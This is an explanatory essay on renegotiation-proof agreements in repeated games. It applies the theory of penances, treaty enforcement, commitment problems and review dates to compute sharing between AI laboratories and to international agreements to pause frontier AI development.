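Suppose two laboratories lend each other computing capacity every quarter. If both share, each gets 3 units of useful work, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one withholds, it gets 4 because it uses both its own machines and its partner's, while the partner gets 0. In any single quarter, each laboratory does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

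Now suppose they expect to do this every quarter and agree that if either ever withholds, both will withhold for good. A laboratory that breaches gains 1 in that quarter and loses 2 in every later one. If it values a unit next quarter at δ units today, it will keep sharing as long as

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

This condition is easy to meet. The discount factor δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next quarter. A laboratory that discounts the future by 2% a quarter meets the condition if it sees at least a 34% chance that the arrangement will continue into the next quarter. It would have to be more patient if its partner took several quarters to notice a breach.

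After a breach, the plan gives each laboratory 1 per quarter forever, although both could get 3 by sharing again. The offender will propose that they resume sharing, and the victim gains by agreeing. An offender that expects this also expects to get 4 now and 3 in each later quarter, so the threat does not deter it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out the inconsistency. The parties believe that sharing is stable because a breach would end it for good, but that same belief gives them a reason to resume sharing after a breach.

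### A punishment that pays the victim

The laboratories can fix this by agreeing on a different punishment, which game theorists call a penance. After a breach, the offender shares for one quarter while the victim withholds, and then both go back to sharing.

| | Quarter of the breach | Next quarter | Every later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach, either party | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Permanent withholding, offender | 4 | 1 | 1 |
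| Permanent withholding, victim | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penance, offender | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Penance, victim | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Under the penance, an offender gains 1 now from a breach and loses 3 a quarter later. The breach is not worthwhile if 3δ ≥ 1, so the discount factor δ must again be at least 1/3.

The offender must also be willing to go through with the penance. If it withholds again, it gets 1 rather than 0 that quarter, but the penance restarts the next quarter and it loses another 3. So it complies under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/3. The victim gets 4 during the penance and would get only 3 by forgiving the offender at once, so it refuses if the offender proposes to skip the penance.

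The offender gained 100,000 chip-hours by its breach. It then lends its machines for a quarter as usual and receives none in return, so it loses 300,000 chip-hours.

A penance also works for the exchange of test findings between laboratories A and B, where each gained 12 by receiving findings and lost 4 by sending them. If B withholds its findings, it saves 4. In the next round it sends them but receives none, so it forgoes 12. The threshold is again a third.

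A penance that requires the offender to disclose findings is harder to enforce than one that requires compute. The victim can count chip-hours as they arrive, but the offender can satisfy a duty to disclose by sending trivial findings. A safer penance would require the offender to open its model to the victim's own tests for a round while the victim keeps its model closed.

### What the parties could agree to after a breach

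Farrell and Maskin called a plan *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no stage of it is worse for both parties than some other stage of the same plan. The penance passes this test, but permanent withholding fails because after a breach both parties would rather return to the beginning. The test assumes that when the parties talk after a breach, they consider only other parts of their existing agreement.

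The weak test accepts too many plans. Two laboratories that never share anything pass it, because their plan has only one stage and so no other stage to switch to. A plan is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it passes the weak test and no stage of it is worse for both parties than some stage of another plan that passes the weak test. The parties are now free to replace the whole agreement, but only with one that passes the weak test. Never sharing fails, since sharing backed by a penance would give both laboratories 3 instead of 1. The plan with the penance passes this test too, because without side payments no other plan would leave both better off at any stage.

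Sometimes no plan passes the strong test. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived independently at the weak test and proposed a different way to strengthen it. In their version, the parties can resist a tempting new plan if at some stage they would in turn want to abandon it for the old one. A set of plans that meets this standard always exists. Farrell and Maskin doubted that this argument for resisting would always convince people in the middle of a negotiation.

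The general condition for passing the weak test is fairly intuitive, at least for patient parties. To punish an offender, the parties need something they can do that leaves it worse off than usual even if it tries to wriggle out, while its partner does at least as well as usual. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the original proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The penance above does not depend on the proof, because one can check it directly.)

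In the sharing example, patient parties can support any division that each prefers to not sharing. The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to cooperation. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that the parties can sustain cooperation at the same discount factors whether or not they can renegotiate. In many other situations, the chance to renegotiate limits what the parties can sustain.

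Two firms that fix prices are one such case. If one cheats, the other has to punish it while still making a good profit, which means charging a price well above cost. The offender can then undercut that price slightly and take the customers. The punisher can partly prevent this by choosing its price at random. Farrell and Maskin calculated that an agreement to share the full monopoly profit holds only if each firm gets at least about 32% of that profit. A firm with 20% would have so little to lose that its partner could not punish it without suffering too. In one game in their paper, a variant of stone-scissors-paper, no cooperation survives.

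For AI agreements, it therefore matters whether the victim can benefit from the punishment. A victim that withholds machine time has little reason to bargain the punishment away, since it can use those hours itself. Stopping a joint evaluation altogether gives the victim more reason to renegotiate, because it loses the results too.

### Why more parties make forgiveness harder to resist

When an agreement has two parties, the victim's gain from a penance only has to outweigh what it loses by not sharing for a round. When there are many parties, the victims also stop cooperating with one another, so their gains have to outweigh that loss too. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) works out what this means for environmental treaties.

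In his model each country chooses whether to cut its pollution. If z countries make the cut, one that does not gets bz, and one that does gets dz − c, where c is the cost of the cut. A country that breaches does penance by cutting while all the others pollute. Each of them then gets b. If they forgave it and went back to cutting, each of N countries would get dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, so full cooperation requires

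N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In one of Barrett's examples, b and d are 3 and c is 4. With two countries, full cooperation gives each a net 2, but a victim gets 3 from the penance, so it insists on the penance. With three countries, full cooperation gives each 5, while each victim still gets only 3 from the penance, so the victims forgive the offender and the agreement breaks down. In another example, b and d are 1 and c is 149. Up to 150 countries can then cooperate fully, but with 150, each gains only 1. Barrett concluded that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among all the world's countries only when they gain little from it.

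A strong norm of keeping promises would not solve the problem. Barrett also considered countries that always comply with the treaties they sign but are free not to sign. In the first example with five countries, two sign and cut their pollution, for a net gain of 2 each, while the other three stay out and get 6 each.

He connected this to a dispute among treaty scholars. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states mostly comply without sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The second explanation fits the voluntary AI agreements fairly well. A laboratory that complies with a memorandum asking for feedback and voluntary improvements has not yet shown that it would comply with a more demanding one.

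An agreement can include more countries if each promises less. Suppose the three countries in the first example each make only 60% of the full cut, while an offender still has to make the full cut during its penance. Ordinary cooperation then gives each country 60% of 5, or 3. A victim also gets 3 from the penance, so it has no reason to forgive the offender. Five countries could each promise only 27% of the full cut, because full cooperation would give each of them 11, and 27% of that is about 3. A broad agreement therefore has to be shallow, because victims will not interrupt cooperation that is worth much more to them than the penance.

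Other economists replied that not every victim needs to punish. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) replaced a single global treaty with two regional agreements, under which only the offender's own region punishes it. This can double the number of countries taking part. Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi went further in *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (2008) by limiting the number of punishers.

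In the earlier example of five countries, where b and d are 3 and c is 4, suppose only one country stops cutting for a round while the offender does its penance. The punisher gets 12 instead of the usual 11, so it would not agree to skip the punishment. The offender gets 8 instead of 11. Its breach gained it only 1, so the threat of losing 3 deters it if δ is at least 1/3. All five countries can then make the full cut.

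*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) showed that the result still holds when countries can choose any level of emissions, not just whether to cut them. If countries are patient enough, they can always sustain an efficient agreement, so they need not choose between a treaty in which a few countries make deep cuts and one in which many make shallow cuts.

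This depends heavily on the weak test, which a plan passes as long as one party objects to forgiveness. In the five-country example, the three bystanders also get 8 instead of 11 while the punishment lasts. Together, they and the offender lose 12 while the punisher gains 1, so the four could pay the punisher a little over 1 to call the punishment off. Farrell and Maskin themselves had doubts about using these tests with more than two parties, because smaller groups can make deals among themselves.

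Barrett's limit probably applies much more to some AI agreements than to others. He assumed that nobody can shut a country out of the benefits of the others' cuts. The members of a shared cluster can deny one member machine time and keep sharing among themselves, so they lose little by punishing it, however many members there are. A joint promise not to train dangerous models is closer to his case because its benefits reach everyone. If the others could punish a breach only by starting to train such models themselves, they would have good reason to forgive it.

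### Kyoto and the euro area

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Under its compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the following period, with 30% added. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits until it returned to good standing. The extra cuts closely resembled a penance, because the offender would do more than its share. The other countries would benefit from these cuts, so they had little reason to waive them.

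However, the offender could avoid the penalty in two other ways. The extra cuts would come off its limit for the next period, but it had to agree to that limit first, so it could ask for a looser one to make up for the penalty or refuse to accept any limit. It could also leave on a year's notice.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized for missing its target. It had promised to bring its emissions 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its government announced the withdrawal, saying that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign permits. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

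In the theory, the other parties keep punishing an offender until it accepts its penance. Kyoto's other members could have done that only by increasing their own emissions or by finding a sanction outside the treaty, and they did neither. Barrett had pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto did nothing to deter countries from staying out, unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that a broad and deep climate treaty would need to enforce both participation and compliance.

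Canada may have left for reasons that had little to do with the penalty. Its government had changed in 2006, and the United States, its main trading partner, had never ratified the treaty. Still, a penance works only to the extent that the offender wants to remain a member.

The euro area's rules failed in a different way. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, members promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. A member that persistently broke this promise could be required to deposit up to 0.5% of its national income a year, and the deposit would become a fine after two years. The compliant members would share the fines, so in principle they stood to gain from punishing.

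Germany and France both exceeded the deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission asked finance ministers to move both cases to the last stage before sanctions. Too few ministers supported this, and they suspended the procedures instead, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. Germany and France could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. Some other governments also had deficit problems and might want leniency later.

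Four members objected, so this was not a renegotiation in the strict sense. Two-party theory does not cover forgiveness over some members' objections, because in it the victim alone decides whether to forgive. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension, but it did not order the ministers to impose sanctions. The members did renegotiate in March 2005, when they agreed on looser rules.

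After the debt crisis, the members reversed the voting rule. From 2011, a fine that the Commission recommended would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it, so an offender's allies could no longer block the fine by withholding their support. Spain and Portugal still paid nothing when they broke the rules, because in 2016 the Commission recommended setting their fines at zero and the governments agreed.

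A multinational AI project that let its members vote on suspending one another's computing time could expect similar trouble. It would do better to make suspension automatic and require a vote to lift it, but the euro area's experience suggests that whoever starts the process must also be willing to punish.

### Talking after a betrayal in the laboratory

Unlike treaties, experiments can isolate the effect of talks after a breach. They typically use a two-round game like one in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006). In the first round, two players get 4 each if they cooperate, but one who cheats gets 5. In the second, they can settle on a good outcome that gives each 3 or a bad one that gives each 1.

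If the parties agree to choose the bad outcome after anyone cheats, a cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. This deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. But if the parties can talk again between rounds, they should choose the good outcome even if someone cheated, so the threat is not credible.

Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström ran an experiment of this kind for *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2012). Some pairs could send each other messages only before the first round, and others could also do so between rounds. As the theory predicts, messages before the first round significantly increased cooperation only among pairs that could not communicate again later.

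David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn found the opposite in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014). Their participants played firms that could collude on price in the first round and then choose between better and worse outcomes in the second. Explicit threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages. When participants could also talk between the rounds, they colluded more. Victims seem to have used the second conversation largely to berate cheaters, which probably discouraged cheating because people dislike being berated, even by strangers.

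The two results may not conflict, because the games and the forms of communication differed. Together they suggest that talks after a breach can add a punishment as well as remove one. Scolding may matter less between governments and large companies, which are used to ignoring it.

Other experiments are a reason for caution about the threshold of 1/3. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player got 40 if both cooperated, 25 if neither did, and 50 for cheating a partner who cooperated. Permanent retaliation would deter cheating if the chance of another round was at least 40%, and the actual chance was 50%. Most students still didn't cooperate, even after much practice. A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible, but each player must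 also trust the other to try it.

### When talks fail

All these tests for renegotiation assume that the parties always spot a better plan and switch to it together. In practice, they are often much slower. They may disagree about whether there was a breach, and a laboratory that denies breaking the agreement is unlikely to agree to a penance. A government that has denounced a rival in public may find it embarrassing to resume cooperation the next month. A company may also refuse to forgive one partner because its other partners are watching. These obstacles make harsh threats more believable than the theory implies, but they also make it more harmful to carry one out by mistake.

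Some economists have added this resistance to the theory. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim in which the original agreement keeps some authority after the parties renegotiate it, so either can insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, this can make forgiveness too risky, because a party could pretend to accept a fresh start, cheat again, and then invoke the original agreement, which has no penalty for cheating during the fresh start. Both parties know this, so neither trusts an offer to start fresh.

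*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) instead models the negotiations themselves. The parties bargain at the start of every round and can pay each other. They carry out whatever they agree on, and if they fail to agree, they spend that round doing what their last agreement specified for a disagreement. This fallback can depend on who breached the agreement earlier, but not on who made the last offer or who rejected it. Without this restriction, a party could arrange to punish its partner for refusing a bad offer, and bargaining power would lose its meaning.

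Side payments can weaken the penance as a deterrent. The laboratories get 4 between them during the penance but would get 6 by sharing, so both would do better if the offender paid to skip it. The victim would accept anything above 1, and the offender would pay up to 3. If the penance is the fallback when talks fail and the two split the gain of 2 equally, the offender pays 2. It then loses 2 in the quarter after a breach instead of 3, so it is deterred only if its discount factor is at least 1/2. It loses even less if it is the stronger bargainer.

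| Offender's share of the gain from settling | Payment to the victim | Lowest discount factor that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1/3 |
| Half | 2 | 1/2 |
| Three-quarters | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| All | 1 | None below 1 |

A laboratory that usually gets its way in negotiations is harder to hold to an agreement, because it can also negotiate a smaller penalty for a breach. The parties can partly correct for this by giving the stronger laboratory more in ordinary quarters, so that it has more to lose. They could also fix the penalty in advance and post it as a bond.

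Bargaining power can weaken rewards as well. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) applies its theory to a worker whose employer promises a bonus for effort that no court can measure. When the bonus falls due, the employer can reopen the terms and keep part of it. The worker expects this and makes less effort. In the paper's example, where both sides' outside options are worth nothing, the most effort the employer can rely on is proportional to the worker's bargaining power.

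This resembles hold-up, except that the employer exploits past effort instead of a sunk investment. An evaluator may be in much the same position if a laboratory has promised it deeper access in return for careful work, since the laboratory can reconsider the promise once it has the report.

Miller and Watson's theory also predicts that, to get the best results when they agree, parties generally have to plan on doing something inefficient when they disagree. Two laboratories that expected to settle every dispute amicably might leave such a plan out of their agreement and rely on goodwill. If one of them then breached, it would not have to compensate the other to avoid a punishment, because they would have planned none.

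A party can punish a breach without putting the most valuable cooperation at risk. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, it still allowed access for safety evaluations. OpenAI lost something it wanted, but Anthropic kept the tests that benefited both companies, so it had no pressing reason to relent.

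## Shifts in power over time, and planned review dates

A threat to withhold compute next quarter deters a breach as long as both laboratories expect their relative power to stay about the same. If one is growing stronger, the other knows that today's terms will not last, and it may do better to leave the agreement immediately.

### Why a rising party cannot promise restraint

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, since some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off. In Powell's explanation, a state that is weak now but will soon be strong would like to promise its rival good terms for the future. Once it is strong it can demand more, so the rival does not believe the promise and may attack while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if each side knows everything the other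 knows. The usual explanation is that each side misjudges the other's strength, but wars often continue for years after both sides have learned it.

The same thing could happen with the shared cluster, without a war, though applying Powell's argument to computing is an inference. Suppose A and B plan to share the cluster for two years, and it is worth 100 a year to them jointly. A could instead lease its machines to another tenant today and earn 130 over the two years, in which case B would make 10 in total. Sharing is worth 200, compared with 140 if they part, so the surplus is 60. But after a year of working with A, B will know enough to run its own cluster, which would earn it 80 in the second year.

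B will therefore accept no less than 80 in the second year, which leaves at most 20 for A. Even if B gives A all 100 in the first year, A gets only 120 by staying, so it leaves and takes the 130. Together they lose 60, although neither has cheated or hidden anything.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the surplus. Let V be the total to be divided, M₁ what the rising party can secure by itself and M₂ what the declining party can secure. Bargaining fails if

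δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

With no discounting (δ = 1), the left side in the example is 80 − 10 = 70 and the right side is 60. If B could make only 65 alone in the second year, A could get up to 135 by staying, and the agreement would survive.

The agreement would also survive if B could add 10 from its savings to the first year's payment, and B would still end up with 70 instead of 10. Powell's model rules this out because a party can hand over no more than the current period's gains. A rich company can often pay in advance, but money is a poor substitute when a state fears losing its security.

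In the military version, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value of the disputed territory. If both states are patient, the declining one attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Slow changes are less dangerous. Powell describes James Fearon's result about states that bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength. The rising state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. By the same reasoning, a laboratory slowly losing ground to its partner would probably keep making concessions, while one that expected a single new model to put it far behind might leave the agreement before that model arrived.

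### Gan's model of a pause

An agreement can become harder to sustain even if neither party visibly gains on the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this for an agreement to pause frontier AI development. In its scenario, for 36 months, a leading country and a follower six months behind stop making their AI systems more capable but continue their safety research. Their computing capacity still doubles every six months. At a review date, each country chooses whether to keep pausing or to resume development in secret.

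The payoffs to each country, before it pays for monitoring, are as follows.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the technology another 4. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each expects half the control, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

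Without monitoring, both countries advance and each gets 1.0. Suppose monitoring would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The other country can respond effectively only within a window of w months, so the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely discovery, the other country restarts its own development and each gets 1.0. Its threat to restart is credible because it would get only 0.6 by waiting.

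A country keeps to the pause if 2.5 is at least as good as a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It takes a 32% chance of timely discovery to make them equal, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. The monitoring must therefore satisfy

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

This is the deterrence bound. The participation bound comes from the cost of monitoring, which is 27m for each country. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than

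m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

Both bounds can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. That is twice its six-month lag, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But a secret programme that starts later has more computing power from its first day, so it catches up in less time.

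| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than accept that much monitoring. At month 24, the monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5.

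Deterrence here means only that cheating would not benefit a country on average. Under the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that could not tolerate that risk would want much more monitoring, which would bring the date forward.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
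|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower copies less, and 59% of its initial progress is its own | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
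| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race | 10.8 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

(At half the cost, the pause is sustainable for as long as the question arises. After month 31.8, it would end on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.)

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind, because it would not depend on copying. If the two are also equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. In that case, Gan has to assume how long a lead must be to be decisive, and if six months is enough, no pause is sustainable.

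Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the payoff of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also chosen. The dates also depend heavily on the assumption that catching up is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a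 country could use it before the other recovered.

When the pause is sustainable also depends on the assumed risk of a race. In the scenario behind the simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, double the figure used in the payoffs. At 80%, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by racing, so it could not credibly threaten to restart. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause is sustainable from then until month 10.4.

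The general mechanism is more persuasive than any of the dates. If the capacity to cheat keeps growing while the gains from cooperation and the cost of monitoring stay fixed, monitoring eventually costs more than it is worth.

Extending this to joint evaluation or compute sharing is an inference. In a compute lease, the tenant's response window is roughly the notice period, because it has that long to find other machines. Anthropic's 90 days' notice from SpaceX would protect it less if a chip shortage made replacements slower to find, even under the same contract. In joint evaluation, a tester's response window is the time between receiving a model and its release. If laboratories released models more often but kept that time the same, testers would have more models to check and no more time for each.

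### Could new terms extend the pause?

Gan solves each review date separately and leaves out repeated renewals and renegotiation. The same payoffs can give a rough idea of what renegotiation might achieve, though the paper does not include those calculations.

More monitoring alone would not preserve the pause at month 24. It would cost the two countries 3.6 in total, but their combined gain from pausing is only 3.0, so no split of the cost would make the pause worthwhile for both.

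The leader could solve this by promising the follower 0.2 at the end of the review period if the follower has kept to the pause. The follower would then get 2.7 by complying, so a 23% chance of timely discovery would be enough to deter it from breaking the pause. Each country's monitoring cost would fall from 1.8 to 1.21. The leader would get 2.5 − 0.2 − 1.21 = 1.09 and the follower 1.49, both more than the 1.0 each would get by racing.

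But the payment leaves the leader worse off, which gives it more reason to cheat. In the example, the leader is only just deterred at 0.2, even with Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If the two split the monitoring bill equally, larger payments could keep the pause going until about month 27. After that, any payment large enough to keep the follower in the pause would tempt the leader to break out.

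Between equal rivals, no payment helps once both windows are too short, because a payment that keeps one country in the agreement makes the other more likely to cheat. They could instead look for terms that increase the total gain, such as matched safety research, find cheaper ways to monitor, or limit new chips. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because computing capacity grows, so it would stop falling if neither country could add any. But both would give up the commercial value of those chips, and they would also have to verify the limit. If none of these measures made pausing worth more to both countries than racing, they would have no terms left to agree on.

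A country that expected such a payment would also have a reason to build more data centres before the review, because the payment depends on how dangerous its cheating would be.

### Fixed terms, escape clauses and notice

States often set an end date when they make an agreement. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) analysed a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement had a finite duration, as did more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

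*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that finite terms act as insurance. States use them more when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Suppose a ten-year agreement is equally likely to bring a state a gain of 6 a year or a loss of 8. On average the state would lose 1 a year, so it refuses to sign. If the agreement instead expires after two years, and the state knows by then which case it is in, it can renew in the good case and leave in the bad one. It then expects to lose 2 over the first two years and gain 24 (half of 8 × 6) over the other eight, so it signs.

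Koremenos (2019) went further and argued that, under common conditions, a finite duration makes a commitment credible. A state is more likely to keep a two-year promise than a ten-year promise it would come to regret. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that not only uncertainty but also the laws and institutions already surrounding an agreement strongly influence how long states make it last.

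Rosendorff and Milner showed that an escape clause, which suspends a party's obligations without ending the agreement, works only if the penalty for using it is neither too low nor too high. Suppose a member of a shared cluster sometimes wants to keep its machines to itself for a quarter. It would gain 2 by doing so in a normal quarter and 10 in an emergency, and would lose 8 by leaving the agreement for good. If the penalty for using the clause is 1, the member will use it every quarter. If the penalty is 9, the member will leave in an emergency, because it loses less by leaving than by using the clause. If the penalty is 5, the member will use the clause only in emergencies, accept the penalty, and then resume sharing.

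Rosendorff and Milner thought that end dates and planned renegotiations were more burdensome than escape clauses and therefore rarer. In Koremenos's sample, the average agreement has no escape clause. The most likely reason for the difference is that Rosendorff and Milner were writing about trade, where nearly every agreement has an escape clause. Trade ministers face sudden pressure from particular industries, and a temporary tariff can relieve it. An escape clause also suits a shared cluster, because the members can resume sharing after an emergency. It is poorly suited to a pause on AI development, because a country that resumed training for three months would keep what it had built.

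The average agreement in Koremenos's sample lets members withdraw. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, pointed out that scholars had largely ignored withdrawal clauses even though they were everywhere. A review in Opinio Juris, *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), compared the article's argument to the idea that breaking a contract can sometimes be good for the economy. A right to leave can persuade a cautious state to join, but it also makes threats to leave more credible.

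States rarely use their right to withdraw from treaties. Between 1945 and 2010 they ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Withdrawal clauses may still have a significant effect, because this count leaves out states that stayed after getting better terms by threatening to leave.

Terms of exit vary widely, as Huikuri (2023) illustrates. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawals for three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not leave until November 2020, and it rejoined under his successor three months later. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing foreign investments for 20 years. If a company built a data centre under an AI agreement,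 a similar rule could stop the host government from demanding better terms by threatening to withdraw.

If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, international law presumes that members may not leave unilaterally. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, adds that a departing state must act in good faith and give reasonable notice, and that it remains responsible for earlier violations. A state that withdraws after its partners discover a breach is therefore still responsible for it, though the partners may still struggle to collect compensation.

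### Preparing for the review

The main objection to a planned review is that the parties will spend the time before it improving their bargaining positions. Suppose A and B will renegotiate the cluster agreement next year and then keep the new terms for five years. As before, a data centre that raises A's outside option from 30 to 50 would raise A's share from 55 to 65 a year. If A spends 40 on the data centre, its share over the five years rises by 50 in total, and B's falls by 50.

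B can also spend 40 to raise its outside option from 20 to 40. The surplus then shrinks to 10 and the division returns to 55 and 45, but each side has spent 40 on machines it doesn't need.

A review can also discourage useful spending. In Bård Harstad's model, for example, countries build fewer wind farms before climate talks. The parties tend to invest too much in what would help them leave the agreement and too little in what would make them easier to exploit.

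*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises a similar objection to a fixed end date for limits on AI. Developers who are confident that governments will not renew the limits can prepare to expand as soon as the limits expire. Everyone also knows in advance when to lobby. Governments could broaden the limits to cover such preparations, but that would make the limits harder to enforce.

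The interwar naval treaties are a partial test of whether states build up their strength before a scheduled renegotiation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice. In March 1934, with a new naval conference due the following year, the US Congress authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits. Japan gave notice that December and walked out of the conference in January 1936 after the others refused to grant it equality. The American programme looks like preparation for the talks, but Congress also wanted to create jobs and replace old ships, and Japan had resented the ratio for years.

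Parties have an incentive to build a stronger bargaining position even without a review date. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms repeatedly with years left to run, after OpenAI had found other sources of computing power. The value of a review date depends on whether the parties can rely on the existing terms until then. If a court would enforce those terms, a long fixed period delays the benefit of building a stronger position, and frequent reviews bring it forward. Under a memorandum that either side can reopen at any time, a party can use a stronger position immediately, so adding a review date does little harm. It may even help by giving a party that dislikes its terms a reason to wait for the date instead of leaving.

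A fixed term solves Powell's problem only if something makes the rising party keep to it. In the two-year example, A would stay if a court could make B accept 50 in the second year, because A could then get 150 over the two years by giving B nothing in the first. Without a court, B would ignore the remaining term as soon as it could earn 80 alone.

The parties can reduce wasteful preparation by deciding in advance what a review may change. For example, they might let it change the price of machine time but not each member's guaranteed share. They can also use a formula, as Intelsat did when it tied shares to use, though members may then try to manipulate whatever the formula measures.

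### Two ways to end limits on AI

Finke's proposal and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, use time very differently. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

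MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting its limits, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. The United States and China would initially form the executive council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that the council can respond quickly.

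| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
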